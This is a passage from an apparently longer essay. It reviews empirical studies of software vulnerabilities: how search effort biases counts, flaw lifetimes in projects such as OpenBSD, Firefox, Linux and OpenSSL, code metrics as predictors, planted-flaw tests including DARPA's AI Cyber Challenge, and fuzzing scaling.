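These records count only the flaws that people found, so a decline could mean fewer flaws or less searching. Suppose searchers find 10 of a program's 100 flaws in a year. They would find about five the next year if either half of them stopped looking or half of the flaws were gone. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem. Nobody could adjust OpenBSD's decline for search effort because vulnerability reports do not record how many people examined the code, how long they spent or how skilled they were.

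The same problem can hide an improvement. If the number of flaws halves while the search effort doubles, the reports stay level.

No test on the counts alone can separate the two explanations, but following a release that has stopped changing can help by removing new code as one possible cause. Debian's "stable" release, for example, keeps mostly the same version of each program for years, and its maintainers add security fixes but few new features.

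*M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted the flaws that affected Debian 7 (Wheezy) from its release in May 2013 until November 2017. The number per quarter rose over that period. Part of the rise may be spurious, because for about a year the count could include flaws that affected only the next release, but the upward trend continued after that year. Wheezy's code was frozen and could not have gained many new flaws, so the number probably rose because people searched harder or reported more of what they found.

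One case study in the same paper comes close to an experiment. Reports of flaws in version 5 of PHP, a language that runs on many web servers, seemed to have settled at about four a quarter when Debian began testing version 7. After version 7 arrived, reports against version 5 rose to about ten a quarter. Of the 93 flaws reported in version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 were already in version 5. The new release probably attracted people who expected to find new flaws.

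OpenJDK, a free version of the Java platform, showed a similar result without the jump. Reports of flaws in version 7 averaged 11.3 a quarter before version 8 entered Debian's testing branch and 10.6 afterwards. Of the 38 flaws reported in version 8 in the second half of 2017, 36 also affected version 7 and 31 affected version 6, which had entered the testing branch in 2008.

*The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, again found no clear evidence that the rate of discovery falls over time, even in stable releases. It also had no measure of search effort, so the fixes may still have helped. But after years of fixing, these programs still had enough flaws to supply a growing number of discoveries.

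### OpenBSD and Firefox compared

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD, from version 2.3 (1998) to version 6.7 (2020), and 1,630 in Firefox, from version 4.0 (March 2011) to version 75.0 (2020). They considered only flaws in C and C++ code.

Dating so many flaws by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a program to estimate from each fix when the flaw was introduced. For each line that a fix changed, the program looked up when developers had last edited it and found the release in which that edit first reached users. The lines often had different dates, so the program recorded both the earliest and the latest. The two dates matched for only 38 per cent of the OpenBSD flaws and 44 per cent of the Firefox flaws.

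The two dates can be years apart. One OpenBSD fix, from November 2017, deleted a 64-line function. Of those lines, 63 had entered the code shortly before version 6.2, and one dated from version 4.5, about eight and a half years earlier. The flaw was a few weeks old if counted from the later date, but more than eight years old if counted from the earlier one.

Counted from the later date, which gives the shorter lifetimes, the median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. A tenth of flaws lasted more than 7.3 years in OpenBSD and more than 4.2 years in Firefox. To compare the two systems at the same age, Shi and colleagues also looked at the first nine years of each. In that comparison, flaws lasted an average of 1,227 days in OpenBSD and 549 days in Firefox.

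Part of this difference comes from the method. The team started its Firefox history at version 4.0 and dated every older flaw to that release, so no Firefox flaw could appear more than about nine years old. The difference also shrinks when the periods match. The median lifetime of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory-safety flaw, was 1,073 days for those that entered OpenBSD before 2011, 603 days for those that entered it later, and 364 days in Firefox.

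For each release, Shi and colleagues calculated the density of flaws in all of its code, in the new code alone, and in the code inherited from the previous release. Overall density fell with every OpenBSD release except 5.6, which had nine known flaws in its new code and six previously unnoticed ones in its inherited code. The density in inherited code changed in almost the same way as the overall density, because most of any release is inherited. The density in new code rose and fell without a clear trend. Firefox showed the same three patterns. The team concludes that both systems became safer, but that developers did not necessarily learn to write safer code.

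The fall is less certain than it looks, because a flaw counts toward a release only if somebody found it by 2020. Suppose a program always has 100 flaws, because searchers find a fifth of those present each year and new code adds the same number. A researcher who stops collecting data in 2020 will know of about 89 of the flaws present in 2010, 67 of those present in 2015, and 20 of those present in 2019. The measured density falls by more than three quarters even though the real density stays the same. Shi and colleagues warn that their figures for the last few releases may be too low for this reason. The effect should be small for OpenBSD's early releases, because searchers had up to two decades to find their flaws, so the early part of its decline is better evidence than the later part.

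On average over the period, each million lines of OpenBSD contained 3.9 flaws that were found later, compared with 45.9 for Firefox, about twelve times as many. The team calls this "residual" density, but it leaves out every flaw that was still unknown in 2020, so it is only a lower limit on remaining density. For example, it excludes the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD in 2026, which must have been in the code for nearly the whole period.

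Firefox can have more flaws at any moment even though each one lasts a shorter time. If the number of flaws is roughly steady, then:

- flaws present = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years

A program that gains 100 flaws a year and fixes each after one year contains 100 at any time, while one that gains five a year and takes two years to fix each contains ten. The lifetimes for the first nine years imply that Firefox gained very roughly 25 times as many flaws per line each year as OpenBSD, counting only those that people later found.

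Some of that comes from the nature of a browser. Firefox released a new version every six weeks, and nearly all of its code runs on data from websites that may be hostile. Attackers could exploit 1,628 of its 1,630 flaws remotely without logging in. Firefox also has far more users and pays bounties for flaws, so people have probably searched it more, which raises the number of flaws found and shortens their lifetimes.

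Some of the twelvefold gap in flaw density between Firefox and OpenBSD comes from how the team counted flaws. They counted each OpenBSD patch as one flaw, even when it fixed several, but split Firefox's CVEs into separate bugs. OpenBSD has 322 flaws, of which 186 have CVE entries and 136 do not. Firefox has 6.2 times as many flaws by this method, but its flaws share 809 CVE entries, so counting each entry as one flaw would give it only 2.5 times as many. If densities changed in the same proportion, the gap would shrink to about fivefold. That would still favour OpenBSD, but because the two were not searched equally, it cannot show which had the higher density of remaining flaws.

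### How long flaws last

Vulnerability lifetimes depend less on search effort than vulnerability counts do. If half of the searchers leave at random, the rest find half as many flaws, but the average age of those flaws stays the same. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) used this property in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, the largest study of its kind. They linked 5,914 CVEs in 11 projects, all mainly in C or C++, to the changes that fixed them, and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436 of them.

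Like Shi and colleagues, they traced the lines each fix touched, but they took a weighted average of the dates. If three of the lines date from 2010 and one from 2014, they estimate that the flaw entered the code in 2011. They checked the method on 1,171 CVEs for which developers or other researchers had already identified the faulty change. These CVEs were in Linux, Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser) and the Apache web server. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by more than two years. On average, though, the method overstated lifetimes by only 117 days, while always choosing the latest date understated them by 347. The team therefore reported averages only for groups of at least 20 flaws.

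| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU (emulates computers) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark (inspects network traffic) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump (records network traffic) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
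| All CVEs | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Firefox's median here is 3.0 years, against ten months in the study by Shi and colleagues. The difference shows how much the result depends on the rule used to date flaws. The ranking also doesn't measure safety, because a flaw cannot be older than the code that contains it. A project that often rewrites its code will have young flaws however well it searches for them. The long lifetimes in OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, and the average of about eight years in curl, partly reflect code that changes slowly.

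Across all projects, the lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, the same pattern as radioactive decay. The mean is 1,501 days, so the share of flaws that last longer than t days is e^(−t/1501). Half last less than about 1,040 days, and about 30 per cent last more than five years. The fit is good up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 per cent of the data.

A constant chance of discovery would produce this exponential pattern, and Alexopoulos and colleagues infer from it that all flaws in a project are about equally hard to find. That conflicts with the idea that easy flaws are found first and hard ones remain, but the data are not decisive. In the paper's figures, the age ranges of one to two, two to four and four to eight years each contain 18 to 23 per cent of the flaws, close to the equal shares that the c/t law predicts if searching is steady. The exponential fits better mainly because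 very young flaws are scarcer than the law predicts. The records miss many of these young flaws, because developers often fix them before the next release without requesting a CVE, and also miss the hardest flaws, which nobody has found yet.

The team has stronger evidence on how long different types of flaw last. In the pooled data, some types seemed to last longer than others, with averages ranging from 3.7 to 4.8 years. The differences were not statistically significant when Linux, Chromium and Firefox were analyzed separately. Some types had seemed to last longer because they were more common in projects where every type lasted long. Within these three projects, memory-safety flaws were found no faster than other flaws.

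Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source code around 2016, but in Linux the average age of memory-safety flaws followed the same trend as that of other flaws up to 2020. The team had expected fuzzing to raise the average age at first, by uncovering old flaws, and then to lower it, by catching new ones early, but found neither effect.

Syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels, had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never received a CVE and so do not appear in the data. Fuzzing also kept expanding to code it had not covered before. Syzkaller's developers reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different research team then found more with a new technique. Of the five longest-lived flaws with known dates, four were memory errors in Linux that had lasted more than 13 years, and syzkaller found two of those four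 in USB drivers. The expected drop may therefore have been delayed by old flaws that kept turning up in code people wrongly thought had already been fuzzed.

The flaws that developers fix are also getting older. Their average age rose by about 43 days a year across the dataset, with clear increases in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server but not in Firefox. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers add flaws about as fast as before, in code that is itself getting older, than that they now add fewer and searchers are working through a backlog. If developers were adding fewer flaws, young flaws would have become rarer relative to old ones, changing the shape of the age distribution. Instead, the distribution stretched but stayed exponential.

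### Old and new code in the same years

A fairer way to test whether code gets safer with age is to compare old and new code over the same period, when the same people were searching both for vulnerabilities. Any change in their total effort then affects both.

Alexopoulos and colleagues did this by working out the age of every line in four projects on 1 July of each year. In all four, the faulty lines were younger than the average line. The ages would have been about the same if flaws were equally common in old and new lines, so the difference suggests that older code had fewer flaws left. In Chromium the gap also widened over time. The team takes this as a sign that parts of the code are maturing, and that almost all discoveries may one day come from code younger than a certain age.

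The OpenBSD data from 1998 to 2005 allow a rough version of the same comparison. In the last of the three periods, lines unchanged since version 2.3 made up about 63 per cent of the code but contained 15 of the 33 flaws that developers fixed. Developers therefore fixed about twice as many flaws per line in newer code. The true ratio may be higher, because the line counts include many renamed old files as new code, but with only 33 flaws, the difference could be partly due to chance.

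Google used the exponential pattern to decide how to make Android safer. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure follows from the average vulnerability lifetime of 4.1 years in the 11-project study, since e^(5/4.1) is about 3.4, and the higher corresponds to an average of 2.5 years. Google therefore concentrated on writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

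The drop shows that much of what people had been finding came from recently written code. The density ratios are less certain, because they are based only on the lifetimes of flaws that somebody found. Suppose that for every 100 flaws that people eventually find, another 100 are too hard for any current method to find. After five years, about 30 of the first group remain, along with all 100 of the second. The total has then fallen from 200 to 130, so the density has fallen by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.4.

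The comparison also fails if people prefer to search new code, as many do because recent changes are an obvious place to look. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search old and very old code very differently. The 25-year-old flaw that curl fixed in 2026 is a reason for some caution about this, because AI tools are so cheap to run on old files that they may check code people had stopped reading.

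### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a rare case in which it is clear when people began searching harder for vulnerabilities. The disclosure of Heartbleed in April 2014 brought money, developers and outside reviewers to a project that had been nearly neglected, although much of the web depended on it. James Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

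Debian's records, which count only flaws serious enough for a security advisory, show the same jump. Alexopoulos and colleagues list 145 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL from 2001 to 2016, including 50 in the last two years. The rate rose from about seven a year to 25. New code could explain some of the increase, but a mean lifetime of seven years implies that most of OpenSSL's known flaws were old when people found them.

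The density of known vulnerabilities therefore rose while the developers made dozens of fixes, as it did for curl in 2026. The developers also simplified the code in those years, so the effect of review on the remaining flaws cannot be separated from the effect of simplification.

The burst did not last, and Debian's records contain only three OpenSSL vulnerabilities for the first nine months of 2017. The new reviewers may have found most of what their methods could detect, or some may have moved on to other projects. Either way, they missed some flaws, since AI scans found more in OpenSSL in 2025 and 2026.

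## Statistical studies of size, complexity and change

Researchers have also compared files within a single program to see whether long, complex or often-changed files contain more vulnerabilities. The results are easy to misread because a file can have more vulnerabilities just by being longer. Suppose one file has 4,000 lines and four flaws, and another has 500 lines and one flaw. The first has four times as many flaws but half the density, so a reviewer with time to read only 500 lines would do better to start with the second.

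### What the measures count

The simplest measure is the number of lines. Branching complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976 as cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it equals the number of decisions plus one. The C function below turns text into a port number, which identifies the service a connection is for.

```c
int parse_port(const char *s) {
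    int port = 0;
    while (*s) {
        if (*s < '0' || *s > '9')
            return -1;
        port = port * 10 + (*s - '0');
        s++;
    }
    if (port > 65535)
        return -1;
    return port;
}
```

The code has four decision points: the `while`, the two `if`s, and the `||`, which evaluates a second comparison only if the first is false. Its branching complexity is therefore 5, or 4 with a tool that doesn't count `||`.

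The function also has a bug that doesn't affect its complexity score. A long enough number overflows `port` before the final check, and on most machines the text 4294967376 is read as port 80. If another part of the program blocks port 80 by comparing the text, an attacker could use this number to get past the block. Moving the last check inside the loop fixes the bug and leaves the complexity at 5.

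Coupling measures count the links between pieces of code. For example, they count how many functions call a given function and how many it calls. Churn is the number of lines that developers add, change or delete over some period. Researchers also count how often developers edit a file, how many people have worked on it, and whether those people were also working on many other files at the time.

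### Picking out vulnerable files

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) tested these measures on Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code but only 66 vulnerabilities listed in the US National Vulnerability Database by April 2009. The researchers compared binaries, the compiled programs and libraries that make up Windows. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the binaries by that measure gives the same order as ranking them by number of vulnerabilities, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

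| Measure of a binary | Rank correlation with number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits | 0.29 |
| Lines of code | 0.28 |
| Total branching complexity | 0.28 |
| Engineers who worked on it and have left Microsoft | 0.27 |
| Churn | 0.25 |
| Highest branching complexity of any component | 0.21 |
| Blocks of code that tests exercised | 0.16 |

All of these correlations are weak, and several probably reflect the size of the binary. Total complexity is the sum of the scores for all the code in a binary, so a large binary scores high even if every function in it is simple. The correlation in the last row probably arises because large binaries have more blocks of code to test and more flaws, not because testing causes vulnerabilities.

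Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a statistical model on two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were vulnerable, repeating this with 100 random splits. The best median precision, the share of flagged binaries that had known vulnerabilities, was 67 per cent. The best median recall, the share of vulnerable binaries that the model flagged, was about 20 per cent. A different model, based on which other components each binary used, had lower precision but much higher recall. This may be because programs that use the same components do similar jobs, such as connecting to the internet, and so face similar attacks.

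In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues tested whether complexity, code churn and developer activity could predict which files were vulnerable in Firefox and in the Linux kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They classed a file as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, which was true of fewer than 1.4 per cent of files. Models that combined all three measures found more than 80 per cent of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 per cent of the others.

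Precision was below 5 per cent, although this result sounds much better than the one for Vista. The Red Hat kernel had 13,568 files, of which at most about 190 were vulnerable. A model with 80 per cent recall would find 152 of those 190, but if it also wrongly flagged a quarter of the other files, that would add more than 3,300 harmless ones.

Much of the contrast comes from how readily each model flagged a file. Shin's team discarded most of the harmless files from the training data to leave equal numbers of harmless and vulnerable files, which makes a model flag files much more readily. In both studies, many harmless files scored about the same as vulnerable ones.

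Combining measures did not help much either. In Firefox, the number of changes to a file was enough on its own to meet the team's target of 70 per cent recall with under 25 per cent false alarms in all 80 trials. In the kernel, the number of developers was the only single measure that met the target in more than half of the trials.

### Flaws per line

In Firefox, the models based on complexity flagged 22 to 34 per cent of the files, but these files held 74 to 85 per cent of the lines of code. Shin and colleagues calculated that, compared with choosing code at random, these models would reduce the number of lines to read by 7 per cent at best and increase it by 3 per cent at worst. The models based on churn, developer activity or all the measures together would reduce it by 16 to 42 per cent.

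These savings can be turned into rough densities. If the flagged files hold a share L of the lines and the model saves a share s of the reading, they hold L / (1 − s) of the vulnerabilities. Taking the middle of each range for Firefox gives:

| Model based on | Share of lines flagged | Share of vulnerabilities in those lines | Density compared with unflagged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 80% | 81% | 1.1 times |
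| Churn, developer activity or all measures | 57% | 80% | 3 times |

The complex files were mostly the large ones. Code changed frequently by many people had a higher density of known vulnerabilities, which fits the earlier finding that faulty lines are younger than average. Each change can add a flaw or bring back an old one. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) collects 76 code changes that reintroduced a vulnerability.

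*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) makes a stronger case against complexity by comparing whole programs. It divides the number of CVEs introduced into each program between about 2010 and 2015 by the number of lines of C and C++ the program gained.

| Program | Average branching complexity | Lines gained | CVEs per thousand lines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
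| OpenSSL | 6.5 | 59,000 | 1.19 |
| NSS (Mozilla's encryption library) | 4.7 | 36,000 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux | 4.3 | 3.6 million | 0.40 |
| Wireshark | 2.9 | 995,000 | 0.29 |

The programs rank in the same order by complexity and by flaw density, but there are only four of them. OpenSSL, which reviewers searched unusually hard after Heartbleed, accounts for most of the difference. The line counts also subtract deleted lines, so if developers replace 10,000 lines with 10,000 new ones, the density calculation includes the new flaws but adds no lines.

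The paper also compares four OpenSSL releases and reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between the number of lines gained and the number of CVEs introduced. The figures in its table give 0.4, and more than a third of all possible orderings of four releases would give a correlation at least that high. CVE density also doesn't rise steadily with the size of the release. The smallest release introduced 0.77 CVEs per thousand lines, the largest 1.2, and the one that introduced Heartbleed 1.76.

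The paper's best evidence comes from two groups that copied OpenSSL in 2014 and removed code from it. OpenBSD developers made LibreSSL, cutting old encryption methods and support for unusual systems. Google made BoringSSL for its own products and cut much more. OpenSSL had about 269,000 lines of code at the time and at least 59 undiscovered vulnerabilities. Blessing and colleagues checked which of the 59 were still in each copy.

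| Part of the OpenSSL code | Lines | Vulnerabilities found later | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by LibreSSL | 60,000 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Kept by LibreSSL | 209,000 | 44 | 0.21 |
| Removed by BoringSSL | 180,000 | 24 | 0.13 |
| Kept by BoringSSL | 89,000 | 35 | 0.39 |

Deleting code clearly removes vulnerabilities. The paper describes the relationship as linear, which fits LibreSSL but not BoringSSL. Google deleted about two-thirds of OpenSSL's code to make BoringSSL but avoided only 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities, so the code it kept had about three times as many known vulnerabilities per line as the code it deleted. Either the parts of OpenSSL that everyone uses had more flaws per line, or people had searched those parts more thoroughly.

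GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) avoids unequal searching by running GitHub's static analyser on every change to several thousand popular projects over five years. The number of potential vulnerabilities grew with the number of lines written, and a line from 2020 was as likely to introduce one as a line from 2016. Shi and colleagues likewise saw no clear trend in the new code of OpenBSD and Firefox. GitHub counted warnings rather than confirmed flaws, and only for errors that its tool had rules for. For those errors, at least, a program with twice as many lines should have about twice as many flaws.

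### Large changes and slow fixes

Linux offers far more data than Vista did, partly because the kernel project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and now gives one to almost any fix for a weakness. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate since then at about 14 CVEs a day, roughly 60 times the rate of 84 a year between 2006 and 2018.

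The team studied 6,464 of these CVEs and used line histories to find the changes that introduced them. The median change added 56 lines and touched two files, and a quarter added 239 lines or more. The median fix added four lines and removed two. Two engineers read 23 of the large changes closely. Nearly all either added a whole feature, such as a filesystem of more than 24,000 lines, or reorganised existing code. In one case, the flaw came from renaming a variable. Most of this was competent work that other developers had reviewed.

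The study does not show that large changes are riskier per line, because it compares flawed changes with fixes and has no sample of changes that introduced no flaw. Even if every new line were equally likely to be faulty, a change of 560 lines would contain about ten times as many flaws as one of 56, so flawed changes would still be larger than average.

Przymus and colleagues also used survival analysis to measure how long the flaws lasted. This method calculates the share of remaining flaws that survive each period and multiplies the shares together. If developers fix 10 of 100 flaws in the first year and 18 of the remaining 90 in the second, the chance that a flaw lasts two years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. The method also counts unfixed flaws up to the end of the data, because leaving them out would make flaws seem shorter-lived than they are.

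The median time from introduction to fix was 5.4 years. A CVE's severity score made practically no difference, but the median varied by kernel version, from 3.0 years in version 6.12 to 7.3 years in version 5.4, which was released about five years earlier. The paper concludes that newer kernels get fixes sooner. Part of that pattern may simply reflect the version's age, because most flaws in version 5.4 must have entered the code before its release in 2019, so any that developers fix today are old.

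*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to 9,800 projects, but measured the time from when a CVE first became publicly visible to the project's last change that mentioned it. The median was 34 days. Projects with more than 1,000 contributors took 68 days, and smaller ones 24 to 28. Projects with more than 100,000 files took 41 days, while those with up to 10,000 took 25. Fixes took 56 days in languages where programmers manage memory by hand, and 27 in other languages. All the effects were weak, and they concern repair rather than the number of flaws. A large project may leave its users exposed for longer to each flaw that becomes public, even if its code has no more flaws per line than a small project's.

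### What simple counts miss

Most of these measures describe one file at a time, but some flaws come from the interaction of files that each work correctly alone. curl's proxy flaw appeared only when an application switched from one proxy to another. A program with n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options, so curl's 312 options make 48,516 pairs. Doubling the number of options would roughly quadruple these flaws if every pair were equally likely to conflict, but most pairs never interact because programmers try to keep components separate. Coupling measures count the links between components, but they don't show whether the code on both sides of a link relies on the same assumptions.

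Timing causes a similar problem when parts of a program run at once and share memory. If two such parts have ten steps each, those steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a flaw may appear in only a few of them. Yet if neither part contains a decision, each has a branching complexity of 1, the lowest possible score. The engineers who read the large Linux changes said typical sources of risk included concurrency and code that passes data between ordinary programs and the kernel.

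Browsers pose a further difficulty because their just-in-time compilers translate a web page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is running. To make that code fast, the compiler leaves out checks that seem unnecessary. For example, it may drop the check on an array's length because nothing in the script appears to shorten the array. If an operation that the compiler treats as harmless can shorten it, the machine code can read past the end. The mistake may be a single wrong entry in the compiler about what one operation can do. The dangerous machine code does not exist until the page runs, so no measure of the browser's source code includes it.

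Churn can also be misleading about old features, since code that nobody changes scores as safe. OpenSSL was much larger than its two offshoots mainly because it kept old encryption methods and protocols for compatibility with older software. In 2007 Microsoft had to deal with a memory-safety flaw in how Vista, then its newest system, handled animated cursors. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable* (2007), the faulty code had been in Windows since at least Windows 2000 and predated the company's secure development rules.

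### Whether complex code only gets more attention

Nearly all of these studies count vulnerabilities that somebody found, so a file may look more vulnerable only because people searched it more. If searchers had found 60 per cent of the flaws in Firefox's frequently changed files and 20 per cent of those in its other files, that alone would explain the threefold gap. Prediction models could make this bias worse, because if security staff search the files that a model flags, they will find flaws there, and the next model will be trained on those finds.

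Differences in reporting can be larger still. From 2010 to 2020, the public catalogue listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues checked the code and found 44 of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities in LibreSSL and 35 in BoringSSL, so most of the gap came from how the projects reported flaws.

Differences in how closely people searched the code are probably a weaker explanation for the results on change. In OpenBSD and Chromium, new code also had more known flaws per line than old code in the same years, though people may have searched the new code more. There is less to explain for complexity, since more complex code in Firefox had hardly any more known flaws per line.

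The bias can also make complex files look safer than they are, because tangled code is harder to understand and the same effort may find a smaller share of its flaws. Running one tool over every file, as GitHub did, equalises the effort but not the share of flaws that the tool detects. To measure that share, researchers need code in which they already know where some of the flaws are.

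## Measuring what a search misses: planted flaws and repeated discoveries

Researchers can plant vulnerabilities in a real program and count how many a search finds, which gives its detection rate for flaws of that kind. They can also have two people search the same code separately and count the flaws that both find. If the second searcher finds few of the first one's flaws, both have probably missed a lot. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and two searchers may miss the same flaws.

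### Thirty reviewers and seven flaws

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to read the code of Anchor CMS, a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including some that the researchers had injected. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore be a difference in willingness to report.

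Hiring more reviewers helps a project find flaws that some reviewers miss through lapses of attention, but it helps much less with flaws that nearly everyone overlooks. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. One reviewer would then find 2.3 of seven flaws on average, five would find 6.1, and ten would find 6.9. But if each reviewer has only a 5 per cent chance of finding one of the seven, ten reviewers will still miss that flaw 60 per cent of the time.

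### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a much larger test with AI systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, the systems had to be fully autonomous, so nobody could steer them toward promising code.

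Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. DARPA staff had inserted 70 new vulnerabilities into projects totaling 54 million lines of code. The teams' systems also found flaws nobody had planted.

| | Planted flaws | Unplanted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 70 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 (12 in Java, 6 in C) |
| Patched | 43 | 11 (all in Java) |

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. DARPA's written results give 86 and 68 per cent, probably because these are shares of the challenges rather than of the flaws. The higher figures fit a total of 63, which is the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, a statement by the US health research agency ARPA-H.

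Both sets of figures pool all seven teams, so a flaw counts as found if any system found it. The detection rate would probably be lower for a project that ran only one of the systems. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws. The rise is only a rough measure of progress, because the semifinal used five projects and the final used 28.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task. This is not the cost of finding a flaw, because a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a warning from another tool, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, which at $152 each comes to about 2,360 successful tasks. There were only 72 distinct flaws, planted or not, so most of these tasks must have involved flaws that other tasks also covered. The total comes to about $5,000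 per distinct flaw. One team working alone would probably have spent less per flaw, because it would not have repeated the work of six others. Neither the $152 nor the $5,000 includes the cost of building the systems.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The systems in the competition found 77 per cent of the planted flaws but probably missed most of the natural ones. If they had found natural flaws at the same rate, the 18 they found would imply a total of about 23 (18 / 0.77) in the 54 million lines, or one for every 2.3 million lines. curl had at least one for every 3,600 lines in May 2026, going by what people reported over the next five months. It is hard to believe that a project as careful as curl had more than 600 times as many flaws per line as the average project in the competition. curl's figure includes many minor flaws, and the systems may have searched some of the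 54 million lines only lightly, but missed flaws are the most likely explanation for the gap.

One reason is that the planted flaws were new, while years of reading, testing and fuzzing had already removed most of the natural flaws that were easy to find. In a heavily audited project, a search should therefore find a much larger share of the planted flaws than of the natural flaws that remain.

The organisers can also plant only flaws they can think of, and they need a reliable way to check whether a team has found each one. This favours known kinds of error that some input can reliably trigger. A flaw that depends on rare timing, or on two components that make different assumptions about a password, is harder to plant and harder to score. The detection rate for such flaws may be much lower, and a test that leaves them out cannot measure it.

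Planted flaws do have one advantage over published ones for testing AI models. A model's training data may include the description of a published vulnerability or the code that fixed it. The model would then score well on a test that used the old version of the program, even if it were poor at finding unfamiliar flaws. DARPA avoided this problem by writing new flaws. Its competition is therefore good evidence that the systems could find and patch unfamiliar flaws, but little evidence of how many natural ones they missed. The finalists later searched other open-source projects and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

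### What more machines can find

A test with known flaws can also measure how the detection rate grows as a search continues. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, did this by running two widely used fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of total processor time.

Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer on 25 programs that each contained at least one known vulnerability. They searched each program for up to six hours and repeated this 20 times because fuzzers choose their inputs partly at random. They had no list of known flaws for a larger set of 263 programs, which totaled 58.3 million lines of code, so they counted the runs that ended in a crash and measured how much of the code the fuzzer reached. They also ran AFL for at least four days on each of six more programs, including OpenSSL and Wireshark.

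To estimate what an attacker could do with many more machines, they took the records of their existing runs and divided all the times by two, four, eight and so on. If one machine found a flaw after 64 minutes, they assumed that eight machines would find it after eight minutes. This is optimistic, because real machines lose time sharing their discoveries. In a preliminary test, 32 fuzzers that did not share discoveries did not do much better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

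Even on this assumption, each doubling of the machines added only about as many new flaws as the doubling before it. When Böhme and Falk plotted the extra flaws against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Finding the same flaws faster took far fewer extra machines than finding new ones. On the programs with known flaws, 512 machines needed less than a minute to match what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

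The explanation starts with a single flaw. Let p be the chance that one random input triggers it. After n inputs, the fuzzer has found it with probability:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance of finding the flaw is about 1 per cent after 10,000 inputs, 63 per cent after a million, and almost 100 per cent after ten million. The search goes from almost certainly missing the flaw to almost certainly finding it within a fairly narrow range of effort.

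A program may have many flaws, some billions of times harder to trigger than others. At any moment, the fuzzer has found nearly all the flaws much easier than the current limit of its search and almost none much harder. Doubling the number of machines moves that limit only a little. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk gave 1,000 flaws difficulties spread evenly over 32 doublings, so each doubling of the machines reaches about 31 more flaws. The same even logarithmic spread produces the c/t law, so the close fit to a straight line is some of the best experimental support for that law.

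If all the remaining flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one were left, doubling the number of machines would instead almost double the chance of finding a given flaw, until that chance was high. Böhme and Falk compare this to buying lottery tickets.

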